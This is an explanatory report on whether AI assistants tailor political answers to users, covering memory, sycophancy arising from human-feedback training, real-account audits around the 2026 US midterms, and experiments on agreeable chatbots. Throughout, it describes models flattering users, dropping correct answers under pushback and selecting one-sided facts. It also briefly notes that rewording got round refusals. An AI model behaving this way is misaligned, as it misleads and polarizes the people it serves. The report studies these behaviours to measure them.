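# Personalized truth versus a shared factual baseline in AI answers

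## What can an AI assistant change from one user to the next?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a program built around a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. People use assistants to look things up, including answers to questions that voters disagree about, such as whether a tax raised prices, whether a vaccine is safe, or whether crime has gone up. Unlike an encyclopedia, which gives every reader the same page, an assistant writes each reply afresh, and the reply can depend on who is asking.

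Personalization is any change in an answer because of who is asking, whether the user requested it or the system inferred it. Much of it is harmless, since a nurse and a ten-year-old need different explanations of how a vaccine works. People disagree about personalization that changes the factual content. Some want assistants to keep a shared factual baseline, a set of factual claims, with stated confidence, that every user receives on a given question. A company could do this by adopting a uniform answer policy, its own rule that the factual content of an answer does not depend on who asks. Supporters of such a rule often appeal to the value of common knowledge, which is a fact that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. Opponents often object on grounds of epistemic autonomy, a person's capacity and right to govern their own beliefs.

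### Five layers of an answer

Suppose a country puts a tariff on imported bicycles. A year later, the price of a typical bicycle has risen from $400 to $420, and domestic factories have hired 2,000 people. Ann votes for the government that introduced the tariff, and Ben votes against that government. Each asks an assistant, which has some idea of their politics, whether the tariff raised prices. Each row below changes only one layer of the answer.

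| Layer | Ann's answer | Ben's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts asserted | Prices did not change. | Prices rose by 5%. |
| Emphasis | Opens with the 2,000 jobs and gives the price rise last. | Opens with the price rise and omits the jobs. |
| Framing | "$20 on something people buy once in several years" | "a 5% surcharge on getting to work" |
| Sources cited | The trade ministry's review | A consumer association's survey |
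| Opinion expressed | The tariff was worth it. | The tariff was a mistake. |

Emphasis covers which true facts an answer includes, puts first or leaves out. Framing covers the words, comparisons and values used to present the same facts. A fact-checker would object only to the top row, where Ann reads something false. But the layers are not independent. If the ministry counts wholesale prices and the consumer association counts shop prices, changing the source also changes the number. And saying the tariff was worth it for the jobs assumes that the tariff created them, which is a factual claim.

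Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, found such differences in ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o. They gave it two sets of four statements on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, one fitting a Republican voter and the other a Democrat, without naming a party. They then asked each persona eight questions. Asked for the world's three biggest problems, the version with Democratic memories listed climate change first, while the Republican version listed environmental degradation third. Both listed inequality second, but the Republican version linked it to unrest and the Democratic version to weaker democracies. The choice of news stories showed no link to the persona. The study is small, with one answer per persona and method for most questions. Two answers to the same Republican persona, one produced through memory and the other through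 written instructions, shared about as much vocabulary (0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1) as answers to the Republican and the Democrat did (0.24), so much of the difference between any two answers may have nothing to do with politics.

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested emphasis more systematically in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked 13 models to comment on invented news items, each containing evidence for both sides. In one, stricter air-quality standards came with a 22% rise in new renewable-energy investment and a 12% rise in manufacturers' compliance spending. A comment that omits either number can still be accurate, but it favours one side. When the user added a first-person opinion, the share of comments that left out one side's facts or arguments rose from 9% to 28%. Three language models, two of them among the 13 tested, judged the comments.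 They also scored partisan slant, the degree to which an answer favours one political side. In a check on 100 responses, their slant scores correlated only moderately with those of human raters (0.63), so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its exact size.

### How an answer comes to depend on the user

The simplest way for users to change an assistant's answers is to ask. They can request an explanation aimed at conservatives, for example, or fill in ChatGPT's custom instructions, a settings box whose contents apply to every later conversation.

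Memory, a feature that lets an assistant draw on a user's earlier conversations, requires less effort from the user. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* distinguishes saved memories, details the user explicitly asked ChatGPT to keep, from chat history. Through chat history, a passing remark about liking Thai food can affect a later lunch suggestion. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT gained this wider use of past chats in April 2025, and a background process selects what to carry over. Users have only loose control over that selection. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu repeated their personas' statements up to ten times and ChatGPT stored nothing, but a discussion of the reasons for legal abortion produced a stored memory after eight prompts. Deleting a detail also takes work, since OpenAI tells users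 to remove it everywhere it appears, including old chats, files and connected apps.

Many assistants place a user profile or earlier conversations before the new question, and the model computes its reply from all of that text together. A line about the user's politics can therefore precede a question about bicycle prices. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of profiles using 3,298 messages, each written to coax a model into agreeing with an invented user. Across 14 models, putting a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also reports more agreement when models had memory profiles, in Claude Sonnet 4, GPT 4.1 Mini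 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no significant change in GPT 5.1.

Users who give no instructions and switch memory off still leave cues about themselves in what they write. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) shows that models can identify the politics of forum users even from posts that are not explicitly political, and do so better when they combine many posts by one person. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested whether such cues affect the facts a model asserts. They added an identically worded question to the end of each of 8,011 real chatbot conversations and measured how likely two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, were to answer "yes". One question asked whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and intense. Across the political questions as a whole, conversations with older people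 led to more conservative answers than conversations with younger people. A shift in probability need not change the answer a user sees, and some people may have stated their age or background outright, so the result does not isolate the effect of writing style.

A user's wording can also change an answer without the model guessing anything about the user. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) finds that when prompts were in African American Vernacular English, part of the change in answers came from the form of the text, measured by its reading level, and part from the race that the model inferred. Fu and colleagues found that the models that changed their answers most in response to a political label tended to change them least in response to a stated opinion, so a company that checks for only one of these effects can easily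 miss the other.

### Why models lean towards agreement

Instructions, memory and wording give an assistant information about the user, and training determines how it uses that information. A well-known fault is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) takes the term from Cotra (2021) and Perez et al. (2022) and presents evidence on where the behaviour comes from.

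Developers commonly tune assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the assistant to produce replies that the second model scores highly. If people tend to pick replies that agree with them, such replies will score higher. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies for 23 features and estimated how each feature affected the human choice. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, though truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. No feature changed the probability of that choice by more than about six percentage points.

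A modest bias in the ratings can still grow in training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this happens when sycophantic replies are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones. For example, if 30% of a model's possible replies accept a false premise but 50% of its top-scoring replies do, training the model towards the top scores makes it more likely to accept the premise.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI listed this among several changes that together may have caused the flattery, and it believed they had weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admits it focused too much on short-term feedback.

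In 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues reanalyzed three collections of human ratings, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used, and separated cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong. In one older collection, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In a newer collection, with raters from five countries, the two shares were nearly equal. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, but not always. In votes on the public site Chatbot Arena, it was large when users were wrong about moral or interpersonal matters.

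*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from successive stages of training. It measured how far a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B" shifted a model's probabilities, separately from how strongly the model had favoured its original answer. Every base model (one not yet tuned as an assistant) already deferred to such suggestions, and did so more when they came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Abandoning a correct answer because the user objected was largely absent from base models but present in every tuned one. Ratings are therefore probably one cause of sycophancy, but cleaning them up would still leave a model that leans towards what its prompt suggests.

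### How this differs from a ranked feed

Social media personalized information long before chatbots did. A ranked feed picks from existing posts and videos and puts them in an order that suits the user. Ann and Ben may see different articles about the tariff, but an article reads the same for both of them once they open it. Its author can answer for it, and a critic can find it and reply. A feed changes which facts and sources reach a person; it does not rewrite the numbers or the verdict inside an article. An assistant can vary all five layers within a text that only one person ever reads. (Assistants that search the web do some selecting as well.)

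In *Your Own Private Truman Show*, a lesson from their online course, Bergstrom and West predict that every user will have a private filter bubble, instead of there being several competing bubbles, each shared by many people. They allow that a human desire for authenticity may keep products that create these private bubbles from becoming popular.

### Six true findings

Emphasis is the layer that looks most innocent, and a small calculation shows how much it can do. Take the claim that the bicycle tariff raised total employment. Researchers have produced six findings that bear on it, all of them true, three for and three against. Each favourable finding is twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false, and each unfavourable one half as likely. The findings are independent of one another, and every reader starts at 50%, which is odds of 1 to 1. Bayes's rule says to multiply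 the odds by the factor for each finding:

- Shown the three favourable findings: 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so odds of 8 to 1 and a probability of 8/9, or 89%.
- Shown the three unfavourable findings: 1 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8, so odds of 1 to 8 and a probability of 1/9, or 11%.
- Shown all six: 8 × 1/8 = 1, so the probability stays at 50%.

If Ann gets the favourable findings and Ben the unfavourable ones, they end up 78 points apart. Nobody told either of them anything false, and both reasoned correctly from the findings they got.

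The calculation assumes that readers do not know how the findings were chosen and treat them as ordinary evidence. If Ann knows that there are six findings and that the assistant has shown her every favourable one, she can work out that the other three were unfavourable, and her confidence in the claim stays at 50%. Suppose instead she knows only that the assistant picks three favourable findings out of six whenever it can. If each finding has a 2/3 chance of being favourable when the claim is true and a 1/3 chance when it is false, at least three of the six will be favourable 90% of the time when the claim is true and 32% of the time when it is false. Seeing three favourable findings should then raise her confidence to about 74%. Knowing how they were chosen helps her correct for the slant, but she still cannot tell how the other three came out.

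Ximenes (2026), in *Co-Construction Blindness and Asymmetric Epistemic Vulnerability in Human-LLM Interaction*, argues that most users don't even suspect that their own history helped shape the answers they get. Products tell people to check answers for mistakes but don't tell them about this influence. The argument is conceptual and relies on one public anecdote and an exchange with a chatbot, so it doesn't establish how many users are unaware. The other weak point is independence, since three findings drawn from the same data would justify a smaller change than a factor of 8.

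A shared factual baseline for this claim would include all six findings, or at least the statement that the evidence is evenly balanced. The assistant could still explain it to Ann using factory payrolls and to Ben using shop receipts.

### The same answer from one company, or from all of them

Cross-user consistency is how far the factual content of answers stays the same when only the user changes. It applies within one provider, so a provider can achieve it perfectly while a competitor tells people something else. If one company's assistant gives all its users the three favourable findings and a rival's gives all its users the three unfavourable ones, both are perfectly consistent across users. But if the tariff's supporters choose the first assistant and its opponents the second, the two groups again hold beliefs of 89% and 11%. This tendency of politically different people to choose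 different AI systems is called model sorting.

Models differ a great deal even before any personalization. Without a user profile, the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately at rates from 0.18% to 47.88%, a spread far wider than the average effect of adding a profile. The test used invented users and messages designed to provoke agreement, so these are not rates for everyday use. But they suggest that a person's choice of assistant can matter more than what the assistant remembers about them.

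A single company can choose to have its own assistant give every user the same factual answers. Uniformity across providers would require several companies to reach the same answers, whether because the evidence is clear, they agree to, or a law requires it. If a shared answer were wrong, a user who tried a second assistant would find the same mistake.

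## Do assistants give people of different politics different answers?

ChatGPT gives people of different politics slightly different answers. The best evidence comes from a test that researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) ran inside people's own accounts in the last days before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Their preliminary results, published on the CITP Blog, show a slight average shift toward the user's own party when ChatGPT could draw on memory. Tests with invented users find larger shifts. None of this work shows an assistant regularly telling Democrats and Republicans contradictory facts about politics, but almost none of it checked for that.

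### An audit inside real accounts

Between 31 October and 3 November, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants first reported their party, ideology and voting plans, and nobody passed those answers on to ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that sent the same set of political questions through each person's account. Some questions covered the Senate candidates' positions on an issue, and others covered the administration's record ("How have the tariffs affected the country?"). Participants also asked whom to vote for if they cared most about a particular issue, such as the cost of living, and what had happened at particular campaign rallies.

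The extension sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, then rated the partisan slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received all four answers together in random order and were not told which had used memory.

ChatGPT writes a different reply every time, even for the same person with the same settings, so one answer with memory and one without would differ even if memory had no effect. Asking twice in each setting shows how much difference to expect from chance alone. On the local news questions, answers with and without memory were at least a point apart on the seven-point scale in 38% of comparisons, but two answers from the same setting were that far apart in 24%. Memory therefore accounts for only the extra 14 percentage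 points.

Turning memory on or off changed the slant by 0.12 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely the ratings spread) more than chance did across all the questions, and by 0.24 SD for local election news. The overall difference is roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, or a fifth more than the usual variation between two answers. Columbia Journalism Review had pointed out that no study had directly tested how personalization affects the way news is presented, so this is a first measurement, and the researchers may still revise it.

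To find out which way memory changes the slant, the Princeton researchers compared each shift with the participant's own politics. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 SD toward the participant's party. Democrats' answers moved 0.11 SD toward the Democratic side and Republicans' answers moved 0.08 SD toward the Republican side, which left the two groups 0.19 SD apart, or about 0.16 points. A gap that size would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The Republican shift alone does not meet that threshold.

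The average combines many shifts in opposite directions. Memory moved an answer at least a point closer to the user's party 19% of the time and at least a point further away 14% of the time. A user could not spot the pattern by comparing two of their own answers.

Most of the obvious signs of bias were missing. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to the voting questions, both with memory on. Turning memory on did not make the websites it cited lean further left or right, or change how warmly it described each candidate, according to software that scores the tone of political news. The researchers therefore suspect that memory changes what the answers emphasize. A count that did not rely on AI judges supports this. With memory on, the share of answers that named the Republican candidate first fell from 56% to 48% for Democratic users. It also fell for Republican users,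 from 59% to 56%, the opposite of what we would expect from tailoring, though a change that small may be chance.

### A week after the vote

The team repeated the audit between 11 and 14 November with 167 users from the same five states. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that the effect of memory on slant was 0.16 SD this time, and the shift toward the user's own party was 0.08 SD. A shift of that size would turn up by chance about 7% of the time, so the second round is not convincing on its own. But the effects were similar in size and direction in both rounds, which makes a small real effect more likely than a fluke.

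In the second round, ChatGPT's behaviour had also changed for all users. When participants asked in the past tense whom they should have voted for, it named a candidate in 34 of 616 answers, 17 with memory on and 17 with it off. The share of its answers to the voting questions that cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles official voting information, fell from 78% before the election to zero afterwards. On a set of news questions that participants asked in both rounds, the average answer scored about −0.9, toward the Democratic side. That is more than five times the gap that memory created between the two parties, so the slant on these questions depended far more on what ChatGPT told everyone than on who was asking. The score does not necessarily mean that the answers were unfair, since an accurate report of a bad day for one party can still favour the other.

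ChatGPT's memory may have contained little about politics in many accounts. At the end of each session, participants asked ChatGPT what it could tell about them from past conversations. It reported conversations about politics, elections or government for 41% of participants in the first round and 50% in the second. If the first round's average shift of 0.10 SD came entirely from that 41%, the shift in their accounts would be about 0.24 SD. That figure is a guess at an upper limit, because ChatGPT can also infer someone's politics from conversations about other things. Still, the calculation suggests that the average shift could grow as people keep their accounts through more elections, which the researchers also expect.

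### Wording, premises and declared politics

Everyone in the Princeton audit sent identical questions, but people on opposite sides of an issue often use different words for it. A model can respond to those words even if it remembers nothing about the user. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) measured how much this wording matters. They built POLI-SHIFT, a set of test questions on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and put the questions to ten models. Seven were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The other three, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, are available only through their developers' services.

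One test used pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", and scored each answer on a five-point scale for the side it took. Changing the terms reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs among the open-weight models and 4.2% among the closed models.

Both figures average results from two answer formats. When the models had to pick from five options, the open-weight group reversed in 24.0% of pairs and the closed group in 7.3%. When they could write freely, as they do for ordinary users, the rates were 9.8% and 1.2%. GPT-6 Luna accounts for most of the closed group's multiple-choice reversals. It reversed in 20.9% of its pairs, while neither of the other two closed models exceeded 0.9%. The 1.2% rate best fits someone typing a question into a commercial assistant, but it comes from small, cheap models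 rather than the companies' strongest ones.

Answers can shift considerably without reversing outright. A second set of questions introduced an assumption, for instance that immigration puts pressure on public services or that it contributes to economic growth, before asking about policy. In free writing, the closed models' answers to the two opposite versions differed by between 0.70 and 1.79 points on the five-point scale. Some of that difference is probably reasonable, since a person who asks how to relieve pressure on hospitals wants an answer about hospitals. But a model that accepts the assumption also leaves a factual claim unexamined. The researchers say they can't separate a change in stance from mere acceptance of the premise, because either may be scored as a change in stance.

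The third test is the closest to personalization. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues placed a short biography of an invented user before a neutral question from a national election survey, and varied the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education. Stated ideology had by far the largest effect, and the other characteristics had little. Answers for a liberal and a conservative user differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points in the open-weight models, 0.61 in Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 in GPT-6 Luna. The researchers left Gemini out of this comparison because it gave usable ratings for only 59% of the biography prompts, and it more often failed to answer when the invented user was conservative. A test that scores only completed answers misses this kind of difference between users.

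Fortune (2025) reported some earlier evidence of this from an MIT study of the 2024 election, in which remarks such as "I am a Democrat" changed models' answers to varying degrees.

### One remembered sentence and the sources cited

The Princeton researchers found no political shift in the sources ChatGPT cited. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) did find a shift, under conditions that made it easier to see. Hagar gave six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic a search tool that always returned the same ten articles for a given question about the midterms. Nine came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and the tenth promoted a false claim or a conspiracy theory. The only thing he varied was a single sentence of memory, inserted just before the question.

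If the sentence said that the user likes to read a certain publisher, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. Stating such a preference is close to making a request, and many people would want the assistant to follow it. A sentence that only identified the user as a Republican also moved citations to the right, by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. Identifying the user as a Democrat had a smaller effect that might be due to chance. All six models already favoured left-leaning sources when they had no memory, so they had less room to move further left.

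Hagar's most worrying result came from giving the models a memory that the user distrusts the mainstream media and is developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity. With that memory, the share of answers citing the misleading article rose by 6.3 percentage points. All of the increase came from Claude models, chiefly Claude Opus 5.5, which rose from 24% to 54%. The three OpenAI models never cited such an article. An answer can cite a false story to rebut it, and Hagar did not score whether each answer endorsed or rebutted the article it cited. The memory is also close to a request for material on election fraud.

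He also tried two occupations that correlate with party in the United States, college professor and real estate broker, but neither changed the sources significantly. That fits the weak effects of race, gender, age and education in POLI-SHIFT. In both experiments, the models responded strongly to users' stated politics but little to other personal details that might hint at their politics.

Hagar and the Princeton team can both be right about sources. His sentence was short and explicit, and it came right before the question. A real account has a long, mostly nonpolitical history, and search results vary between requests, so a similar preference could easily get lost. His software was also a research tool, not the ChatGPT or Claude that customers use.

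### What the developers test

Companies publish evaluations of political bias too, but they have concentrated on a different question. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic running from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. One charged version asks why the country doesn't use the military against an invasion at the border, and its liberal counterpart asks why it is funding "racist border militarization". Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers for five faults:

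- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to engage without a good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than the models before them. They stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts but showed more bias on charged ones, especially liberal ones. When bias appeared, it was most often a personal opinion, one-sided coverage or amplified language. The company ran the same grader on a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias.

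That last figure doesn't contradict the Princeton audit, because the two measure different things. OpenAI's figure is a share of all ChatGPT use, including recipes and code, and its grader scores one answer at a time. Suppose Ann's answer about the bicycle tariff gives a little more room to the new jobs and Ben's gives a little more to the higher prices. A grader could pass both as accurate and reasonably balanced, and only a comparison between users would show that the answers differ in a direction that matches their votes. OpenAI's evaluation varies the slant of the question but not the person asking it. It also leaves out web search, where the effects that Hagar found would arise.

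Anthropic has reported political bias for each of its models since February 2025, using its Paired Prompts method, which compares a model's responses to requests on the same topic from opposing political sides. This can catch a model that writes a good essay for one side and a poor one for the other. But this method also varies the request but not the user's history. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked OpenAI in October 2026 about chatbots and the midterms, a spokesperson pointed to a page saying that the company continues to monitor bias to keep ChatGPT politically neutral. A model can be neutral on average and still lean toward each user's side, because if answers to Democrats move left and answers to Republicans move right by the same amount, the average stays the same.

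### Do the stated facts change?

Most researchers have measured opinion and emphasis, which are easier to measure than facts. When Karadal and Keküllüoğlu asked ChatGPT how climate change affects the world, the answers hardly differed between their Republican and Democratic personas. Every answer covered damage to the environment, the economy and human health. When they asked whether voter registration should be necessary, ChatGPT answered yes for all the accounts with political memories and gave similar reasons, such as preventing fraud. It also mentioned problems with the current system to the account with Democratic memories, but not to the one with Republican memories. This is a clear difference in emphasis, but it rests on single answers, and the researchers did not check any of them for accuracy.

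For *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, including abortion access, gun control and the trade deficit. They repeated every request for 100 invented Americans whose profiles gave details such as age, sex, education and occupation. Software then scored how similar the lists were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. Average scores ran from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Grok 4. The lists were most similar on the trade deficit (0.92), where official statistics settle most questions, and least similar on housing costs (0.82).

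To see how much of this was chance, the researchers also had each model answer one question, on the health effects of genetically modified food, 100 times for the same invented person. For 20 of the 25 models, answers to different people varied more than repeated answers to that one person. When the researchers compared only the names of organisations, agencies and other entities in the answers, this was true of 14 models, about what chance would produce. They conclude that the profile mostly changed what the answers emphasised, not which things they mentioned. But a control with one topic and one person cannot show how much answers about abortion or the border would have varied by chance.

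Asked whether the US–Mexico border is secure, Qwen3-Max began some answers with facts about enforcement and others with the geography of the border. The people who got enforcement were 39 years old on average, and those who got geography were 21. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave minors simpler explanations, comparing border papers to a library card. Almost nobody minds that kind of adaptation, but it lowers a model's score just as a politically selective answer would. The method can also miss contradictions. "Prices rose by 5%" and "prices did not rise" are about the same subject in nearly the same words, so a measure of similar meaning can rate them as close although one of them must be false. Because the profiles did not state a party, the scores are also weak evidence of how answers differ between Democrats and Republicans.

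*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) is the only study here that compared real accounts on questions with a correct answer, and it was not about politics. The researchers had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste 13 prompts into their own accounts, including two multiple-choice questions from a college medicine test. On one of these questions, the accounts produced all four possible answers, including some that the same models never gave when the researchers queried them repeatedly without any user history. So people using the same product received different answers to a factual question. But the researchers had deliberately picked questions that the models already answered inconsistently, and each participant asked each question only once. The results therefore can't show whether users' histories caused the differences or the product's answers simply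 vary more than the bare model's.

The table shows which of the five layers each of these studies covers.

| Study | What varied | Layers measured |
|---|---|---|
| CITP Blog | Memory on or off, in real accounts | Emphasis, framing (as tone), sources, opinion |
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues | Loaded terms, premises, an invented user's biography | Opinion |
| Hagar | One sentence of memory | Sources |
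| Karadal and Keküllüoğlu | Opposing views stored in ChatGPT | Emphasis, framing, opinion |
| Banyas and colleagues | Profiles of invented users | Emphasis (which facts an answer lists) |
| OpenAI | Slant of the question | Emphasis, framing, opinion |
| Wang and colleagues | Real accounts against the bare model | Facts asserted (two medical questions) |

The Princeton team inferred that the answers differed in emphasis by ruling out sources and tone, but nobody has reported checking whether the numbers and claims also changed. The experiment by Kearney, Binns and Gal with earlier conversations shows that the facts could change, but it used two open models, not a commercial assistant. An auditor could test this directly with FActScore, an existing method mentioned by Banyas and colleagues that breaks a long answer into separate claims and checks each against outside sources. The auditor could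 apply it to four answers per account, as in the Princeton design, and count the claims that appear only for one party or that contradict each other.

### Judges, invented users and test conditions

Most of these results depend on a language model to score each answer's politics. Bias in those scores is less of a problem when comparing answers with memory on and memory off. If the model scores every answer half a point too Democratic, the error cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. The same error would remain in the −0.9 average for news, which is one reason to treat that number with more caution than the gap between the parties.

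AI judges are also less reliable for rates than for averages. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared their three AI judges with human raters on 200 answers from open-weight models. The judges' median score was within one point of the human score 95% of the time, but it fell on the same side of the issue only 80.5% of the time. A half-point disagreement near the middle of the scale barely affects an average, but it can turn a neutral answer into a reversal. As a result, the open-weight models' reversal rate in free writing ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the judge. All three judges always found the same direction of effect. They agreed less with one another on the closed models' answers, so the 1.2% rate for those models is even less reliable.

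A more basic problem with invented users is that their politics come as a label. Real accounts rarely contain a line reading "the user is conservative" directly above the question. Wang and colleagues tried several ways of imitating their 800 real users and found that written profiles produced even more varied recommendations than the real accounts did. This suggests that POLI-SHIFT's gap of 0.6 to 1.5 points is larger than a typical user would see. But some users do state their politics, and for them the invented biographies are a fair imitation. NPR followed a West Virginia voter who spent hours going over his ballot with ChatGPT and told it that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement.

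The remaining problem is that most of the experiments above used the API, the channel through which software developers send requests to a model. The API is cheap and easy to control, but a consumer app adds its own instructions, search tools and memory, and *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) notes that researchers cannot fully recreate that environment through the API. Answers can differ greatly between the two. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Through the API, Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer the same question, although Convovo's lead researcher said that simple rewording got round the refusals.

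Studies of real accounts avoid these problems but give researchers less control. The Princeton researchers could switch memory off, but ChatGPT often still has access to a user's full name, approximate location and usage data, so the "off" answers are not fully anonymous and the audit may miss some tailoring. The researchers also can't tell which memory caused which change. Both rounds covered a single product within two weeks of one election, among people willing to install an extension that queried their accounts. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that companies often update their products without announcing it, so even a perfect audit would need to be repeated.

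## How do tailored answers change what people believe?

The effect depends on whether the assistant tailors its conclusion or only its explanation. Chatbots that fit their conclusion to the user's opinion make people more certain and more extreme, and people tend to see these chatbots as unbiased. Chatbots that keep the information accurate and adapt only the explanation can make beliefs more accurate, although plain text with the same content may work just as well. Nearly all of this evidence comes from short experiments in which researchers told a chatbot how to behave. Those instructions changed the chatbot's answers much more bluntly than memory did in real ChatGPT accounts, where the shift was slight, so the experiments are better evidence of what tailoring can do than of what it does now.

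### Chatbots that agree with the user

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested agreeable chatbots on political issues in three experiments with 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to validate one group's views on gun control and to question another's. A third group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, and a control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Before and after the conversation, everyone rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 and 1,019 people, on abortion, immigration and universal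 healthcare.

Talking to the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning chatbot made them less so. After talking to the validating chatbot, mild supporters and mild opponents of gun control both tended to become firmer in their positions, so the same product can move two people's views further apart. Participants who used the validating chatbot also rated themselves further above average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

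An agreeable chatbot usually praises the user's opinion and supplies facts that support it. The third experiment, which had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, separated the two. Some of the agreeable chatbots gave facts about the topic, and others only offered validation. One-sided facts were the main cause of the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation explained why people enjoyed the conversation. Because the harm came mainly from which facts the chatbots emphasized, a company that removed the compliments from its assistant could leave most of the effect on beliefs in place. The work was still an unreviewed preprint when Hedrih wrote about it in January 2026.

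Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how people in personal disputes respond when AI agrees with them. Across two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum, as the person the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum, then rated how much they were in the right. The reply that took their side raised that rating by 2.07 points on a seven-point scale in one experiment and by 1.55 in the other. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Those with an agreeable chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or make amends.

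The agreeable chatbot in that last experiment was realistic, since it endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did at the time. But both groups received advice, so part of the gap may come from the critical chatbot making people less sure they were right. Disputes between friends also rarely have a factual answer, so the experiments are better evidence of how agreement affects judgement than of how it affects knowledge. The effect for people's own conflicts was about half the largest effect found for imagined ones. Long-held political convictions may well change even less.

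Whether participants were told the reply came from an AI or a person made no significant difference. But agreement had more influence on people who thought their adviser was objective. An assistant's reputation for neutrality therefore has a drawback, because it also makes the assistant's flattery more convincing.

### Why careful reasoning does not protect the user

These results can occur without vanity or lazy thinking. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that a perfectly rational user can go wrong in the same way.

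In the model, a user starts with some evidence, d₀, and uses Bayes's rule to give each hypothesis h a probability, p(h | d₀). The user then picks one hypothesis, h*, with a chance equal to its probability, tells the chatbot about it and asks for more evidence. An unbiased chatbot ignores h* and reports evidence as it occurs in the world. If the true hypothesis is among those the user considers, enough of this evidence will lead the user to it. A sycophantic chatbot draws the next piece of evidence, d₁, from p(d | h*), the distribution of evidence expected if h* were true. The user doesn't know this and updates as though the chatbot were unbiased.

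Averaged over the hypotheses that users might name and the replies they might get, belief does not move at all:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Users name each hypothesis in proportion to how probable they think it is, so the replies taken together match what users already expected. But each user keeps receiving evidence typical of the hypothesis they named, and becomes increasingly certain of it whether or not it is true.

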